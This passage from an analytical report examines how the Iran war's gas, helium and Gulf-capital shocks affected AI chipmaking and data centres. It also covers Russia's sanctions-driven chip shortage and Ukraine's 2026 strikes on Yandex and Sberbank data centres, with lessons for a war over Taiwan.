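The price of electricity would have to rise about eighteenfold before TSMC lost money. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, the price of European gas would almost quadruple after a year-long closure, and TSMC would still be very profitable if Taiwanese electricity prices rose as much. TSMC could also pass the cost on to Nvidia, which keeps 70% to 75% of its revenue after paying for the chips it sells.

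High profits help only if there is electricity to buy. If Taiwan ran out of gas, the government would have to ration power, and Epoch AI expects it to put chip factories ahead of other businesses. Taiwan said that a large gas-producing country had promised to meet its needs. Neither that promise nor priority for chip factories would help much in a blockade, because tankers could not reach the island at any price.

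**Electricity for data centres**

American data centres were largely protected from the rise in gas prices. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid up American prices.

Existing data centres in Europe and Asia were also unlikely to shut down. Running an H100 for a year takes about $1,000 of electricity at American prices, while renting it out brings in over $15,000. Planned data centres were more at risk. Epoch AI thought a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could make some of them unprofitable. The United States might eventually take over many of those projects, though it would need enough sites with grid connections.

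**Helium**

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and to keep other gases away from them. The Gulf, mainly Qatar, supplies about a third of the world's helium, so losing that supply was a proportionally bigger shock than losing the Gulf's natural gas.

By one estimate, chipmaking uses 24% of the world's helium. If the Gulf's third of the supply were lost, chipmakers would need only 36% of what was left, and they could pay more than most other buyers. South Korea said it had enough helium to last through June. Its memory makers were looking for more in the United States, which produces another third of the world's supply, but shipping it to Korea in time might be difficult.

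**Gulf capital**

Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment the most important direct danger. State investment funds in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, and the region had reportedly committed about $300 billion to AI. Much of this wealth comes from oil. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the Strait of Hormuz, while the pipelines that bypass it carried a little over 5 million.

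Even so, the Gulf invests only tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while total AI investment may soon exceed $1 trillion. The four hyperscalers alone raised their 2026 spending plans by roughly $80 billion between January and October. That increase could have replaced much or all of the Gulf's money if all of it had been lost, but it would not have reached every start-up that depended on the Gulf.

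**How the predictions turned out**

| Part of the supply chain | Risk of disruption, as Epoch AI saw it in April | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Low | TSMC's sales beat the top of its forecast |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | Hyperscalers raised their spending plans |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Investors and analysts expected more projects, partly at the Gulf's expense |
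| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Amazon sites stayed offline, but large projects continued |
| Investment from the Gulf | High | Gulf funds were still discussing large investments in November |

The overall prediction held. The test was fairly demanding because the strait was closed or dangerous for most of the nine months after the war began, though it reopened for a while in June. TSMC's strong sales make it very unlikely that shortages of power or helium stopped much chip production, but they do not show how much more chipmakers had to pay.

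The danger has been least visible in Gulf investment. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a part in a $20 billion to $30 billion investment in OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Those talks may not lead to payments, and a fund that loses oil income can keep investing for a year or two by selling other assets before it has to stop.

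### What Russia could still buy

Russia has had a much harder time because sanctions cut its supply of chips. TSMC and Nvidia stopped supplying it in 2022. In 2024 its imports of graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips needed for AI were 84% lower than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*.

Russia could still buy enough chips for a university, but not for a frontier developer. United24 Media reports that Moscow State University built a $37.4 million supercomputer from Nvidia parts that were bought through a Chinese intermediary and listed in the purchase documents under the invented brand name "SOLAR PEAK". At $40,000 per chip, that money would pay for fewer than 1,000 chips even if the university had bought nothing else. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent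 of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

Even this trade seems to be dwindling. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that unofficial imports of GPU servers, once in the thousands, have fallen sharply. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service says that only single machines now get in. The service is hardly neutral, but the Russian report also describes a decline.

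Russian companies have turned to three substitutes.

- They use older chips more heavily. Use of GPUs in Russian clouds grew 507% in a year, to about six times its previous level, and the most common model among companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*.
- They rent computers abroad. Spending on foreign IT services, which include cloud computing, rose by almost a third to 75 billion roubles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence.
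- They would like Chinese chips. But Huawei already has enormous orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* (2026) points out.

Russia makes no comparable chips. CNews reported that a government working group proposed in October to allow foreign AI hardware in the systems that run critical infrastructure, because there was no Russian alternative.

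Russia is short of data centres, money and technology workers as well as chips. It has about 1.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. The Moscow region was due to add only 66 megawatts in 2026 instead of the planned 199, and its power grid is close to its limit. The war has diverted money to the army and driven many technology workers abroad. The investor Stepan Gershuni said that a serious competitor to the leading models would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, which Russian companies do not have, according to UNIAN's summary of a New York Times report.

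The Russian government still wants to compete in AI, and Vladimir Putin has made it central to his plans for economic growth. Military uses have also expanded, including drones that steer themselves to a target. Russia is therefore a clear case of war reducing a country's ability to compete while its government's ambitions stayed high, though the government has not spent the money a frontier model would need.

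### Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centres

In October 2026 Ukrainian attacks began to destroy computing capacity that Russia could not replace. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centres for about a month, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the Ukrainian attacks retaliation, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

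Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, between 8 and 11 October. They struck a Sberbank AI centre on 14 October and a site serving the social network VK on 18 October, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). The first Yandex site reportedly housed two of the company's three AI supercomputers (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026).

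The sites Ukraine hit held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Ukraine did not destroy all of that capacity, and Yandex moved many services to other sites. But full repairs could take up to six months, and about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data is permanently lost.

The damage to AI may be worse. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), citing an investigation by the publication T-invariant, says all three Yandex supercomputers shut down. The data centres cooled their servers with outside air, so soot from the fires got into the machines and caused short circuits. UA.News says replacing the Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020, could take years. As a Ukrainian outlet reporting an enemy's losses, it may have overestimated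 the delay, but Yandex clearly cannot just order new chips.

A country that could still buy chips would recover from the same attack much faster. If it lost 11% of its compute while its stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, it would recover in about six weeks. If its stock was growing only 15% a year, as the American stock might in the first year of a Taiwan war, it would take about ten months. Russia is probably closer to the second case, or worse off.

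Like the UAE, Russia is looking for safer places to build data centres. Putin has approved a programme to put them in the coal regions of Kuzbas and Yakutia, which are far from Ukraine and have old mines that could protect them. These regions have slower network connections and fewer technicians, so Russia would give up some performance for safety.

### Russian models depend on Chinese ones

Despite all this, Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in September that Russian models were only about six months behind Chinese ones, Kommersant reported. He thought Chinese models were another six months behind American ones, which would put Russia about a year behind the leaders. Gref blamed the gap on compute and wrongly said that Chinese companies faced practically no limits on it. Sberbank develops its own model, GigaChat, so he has reason to make the gap sound small.

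A year is a surprisingly short lag for a country with so few chips, and one explanation is that Russian developers can download what others have built. Even the most technically advanced private Russian institutions now build their AI on Chinese foundations, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Russian cloud customers have also been switching to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

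Open models let Russia follow advances at the frontier without paying for most of the training behind them. They help it much less to get ahead, and it still needs chips to run them for millions of users. According to Bloomberg, as translated in Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), Russia is unlikely to create its own frontier models. That seems right, and the October strikes have made such models even less likely.

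### Why a war over Taiwan would be different

The Iran war made chip factories' supplies more expensive, but the factories kept running. A war over Taiwan would stop them, and TSMC could not prevent that by spending more, however large its profits. The rise in hyperscaler spending during 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of how much compute those companies could get in a war with China.

Russia lost its supply of chips, but it was never close to leading the race and could turn to China as another supplier. If the United States lost its supply, it would have no such alternative and nobody ahead of it to copy. Russia's experience shows how well a follower can keep up when others keep publishing their models, but not how fast the frontier would move if the leading country had few new chips.

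Ukraine bombed AI supercomputers in Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This counts against the idea that any physical attack on a nuclear power's data centres would lead to nuclear war. But the two countries had already been fighting for more than four years, and Yandex's models posed no threat to Ukraine's survival. An American strike on a Chinese superintelligence project in peacetime would be a far greater shock.

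It is also hard to tell from either war whether the fear of losing compute can prevent a war. Russia depended on TSMC and Nvidia for chips when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Putin had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but the prospect of losing those chips did not stop him. However, he invaded nine months before ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any government valued AI chips as highly as Washington and Beijing do now, and he may have expected a short war and weaker sanctions.
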